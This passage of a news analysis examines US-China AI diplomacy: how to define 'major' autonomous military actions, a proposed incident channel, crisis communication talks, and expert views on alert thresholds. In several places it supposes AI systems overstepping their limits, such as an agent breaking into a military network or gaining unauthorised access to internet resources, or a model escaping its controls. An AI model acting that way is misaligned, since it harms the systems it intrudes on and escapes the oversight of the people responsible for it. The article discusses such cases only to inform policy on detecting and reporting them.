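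Negotiators could instead define an action as major if it needs a senior officer's approval. This would be easy to apply, since each military already has such rules, but it would be circular, because a person already approves those actions. It could also bind the two sides differently. The PLA's command is more centralised, so an action that an American captain could order might need a general's approval in China.

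Defining a major attack by its target would better address the danger of inadvertent escalation. The two governments could count any attack on the other's crewed ships, crewed aircraft, territory or nuclear command systems as major, whatever its size. A ship's automatic gun could still shoot down incoming missiles, but software could not decide by itself to fire on the other country's patrol boat. Both militaries might resist this because they want drones that can keep fighting near Taiwan after jamming cuts their links.

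Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials would need such scenarios to check which dangerous cases each possible definition leaves out before choosing one.

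Domestic rules would be stronger evidence of a commitment than another statement. As of early December, no Pentagon order putting Bessent's words into effect appears to be public, nor does any Chinese equivalent. On 30 September, less than a week after the Washington summit, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could comply with all three of Bessent's promises if people launched its operations and "major" meant something large. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

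### Where a military failure would go

Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. The part about testing seems to have been written with commercial AI in mind, since "release" is a term for companies' models rather than for weapons that armed forces field. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists other subjects he had raised, including autonomous agents that people cannot control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

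A military failure could still count as a "serious incident", since nobody has publicly excluded it, but the published descriptions do not include it. They also do not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

The Pentagon and the PLA have a separate Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth. The ministry is probably right, because a Pentagon release published by Defense-Aerospace (2020) describes a first meeting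 by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. The discrepancy may have arisen because the November session was the first since the Washington summit.

In 2020 the group included people closer to operations, from Indo-Pacific Command and the Joint Staff on the American side and from the PLA's Joint Staff Department and Southern Theatre Command on the Chinese side. It met days before a US election, amid unfounded rumours that Trump planned to attack Chinese-claimed islands, according to South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*. The two sides agreed on the need for timely communication during a crisis and assessment afterwards. No findings from such an assessment appear to be public.

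Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side at the 2026 meeting, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation led the Chinese side. Both work on policy, and they are the only officials named in accounts of the meeting. The two sides discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly. China's defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither the ministry's account nor UA.News' summary of the Pentagon's account mentions AI.

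| Arrangement | American lead | Chinese lead | Published purpose | Military AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Treasury | Economic and trade officials | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Not mentioned |
| Incident channel | Not announced | Not announced | Warn of serious AI incidents | Neither included nor excluded |
| Crisis communication working group | Pentagon policy office | PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation | Avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation | Could fit, but not mentioned |

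Suppose software on a Chinese surveillance drone mistakes an American destroyer for the ship it is meant to land on, and the drone dives towards it. The destroyer's captain might have less than a minute to react. The PLA unit that controls the drone would be the first to know about the mistake. If China used the new channel, and economic officials ran it, the unit's report would have to go up to the Central Military Commission, across to the economic officials and then to the US Treasury. The Treasury would have to find the right person at the Pentagon, who would have to reach the captain.

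A defence channel would remove several of those steps, though it would still be too slow for the captain. The civilian channel would work better if a company's AI agent accidentally broke into a military network, because the company's engineers would understand the problem and the defence ministries might not. Each channel would need a way to pass messages to the other, but no public plan describes one.

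The most practical place to address military AI may be a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which a single clause could extend to uncrewed and AI-enabled systems. China's foreign ministry said on 26 September that the two sides had agreed to speed up and complete preparations for the memorandum. As of the November meeting, the Pentagon had given no details of specific agreements.

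Pentagon officials told the PLA in December 2025 that they supported a wider range of military communications, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). The two militaries also held their regular maritime talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit and reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Those talks could cover a collision with a drone, but probably not a mistaken intelligence report.

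### What would make the channel work

Public statements do not specify who would answer an alert or what they would do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

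Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This is a fairly clear test, since investigators can often establish that an intrusion happened even if they cannot explain it.

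Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. This division is simpler than her earlier seven-part list and easier to use in a hurry, but it would miss failures in ordinary military use, such as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo.

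Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. That would keep the number of alerts small, but it would also exclude near misses.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China has little reason to accept limits because it is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps each government understand the risks.

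These experts disagree mainly about how much to expect. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be built on. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides protected the sensitive information in it. McGuire's pessimism is easier to defend given the record since 2023, because the governments have agreed on what to do much less often than they have agreed to talk. But a channel for short notices requires less than the limits he doubts China would accept, so it could work even if he is right about the relationship.

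Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchanges about safety incidents and ways of testing models, but says China would not accept a framework "defined unilaterally by the US". She would probably expect China to refuse an exchange of testing practices that consisted only of American officials explaining their standards. Sun thinks the notification system doesn't need strategic trust, because it relies on both countries having the same weaknesses.

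Both sides have a reason to create the channel because they share a weakness, but each will need to trust the other's messages to use it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks a notification mechanism would be easy to set up and that the harder question is whether the governments will use it effectively. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

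### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the round of talks due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. If the promised "exchange" was simply their meeting, as the Korea Times had suggested it might be, the governments met their deadline. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials by early December or reported any exchange of testing practices.

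There is also no public report that the incident channel has opened or been used. An alert could have gone unannounced, since both governments would have reasons to keep it quiet. A working channel would probably be harder to keep secret, because companies and agencies would need to know whom to contact.

Bessent has been the main American advocate of the channel, but his remarks may have made it harder for it to work. In the interview about military AI, he said that Chinese models were dangerous and that any AI-based attack "comes from" them. If a Chinese official reported that a Chinese model had escaped its controls, Washington could use the admission to support that claim. Bessent needs Beijing to believe that it can report a failure without giving him an argument for tighter restrictions.

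Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their officials have left the tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce for that meeting. Neither government has published plans to discuss military AI, the definition of "major" or the rules for the incident channel there. When asked in November about possible visits to China afterwards by Hegseth and the head of Indo-Pacific Command, China's defence ministry did not confirm them.
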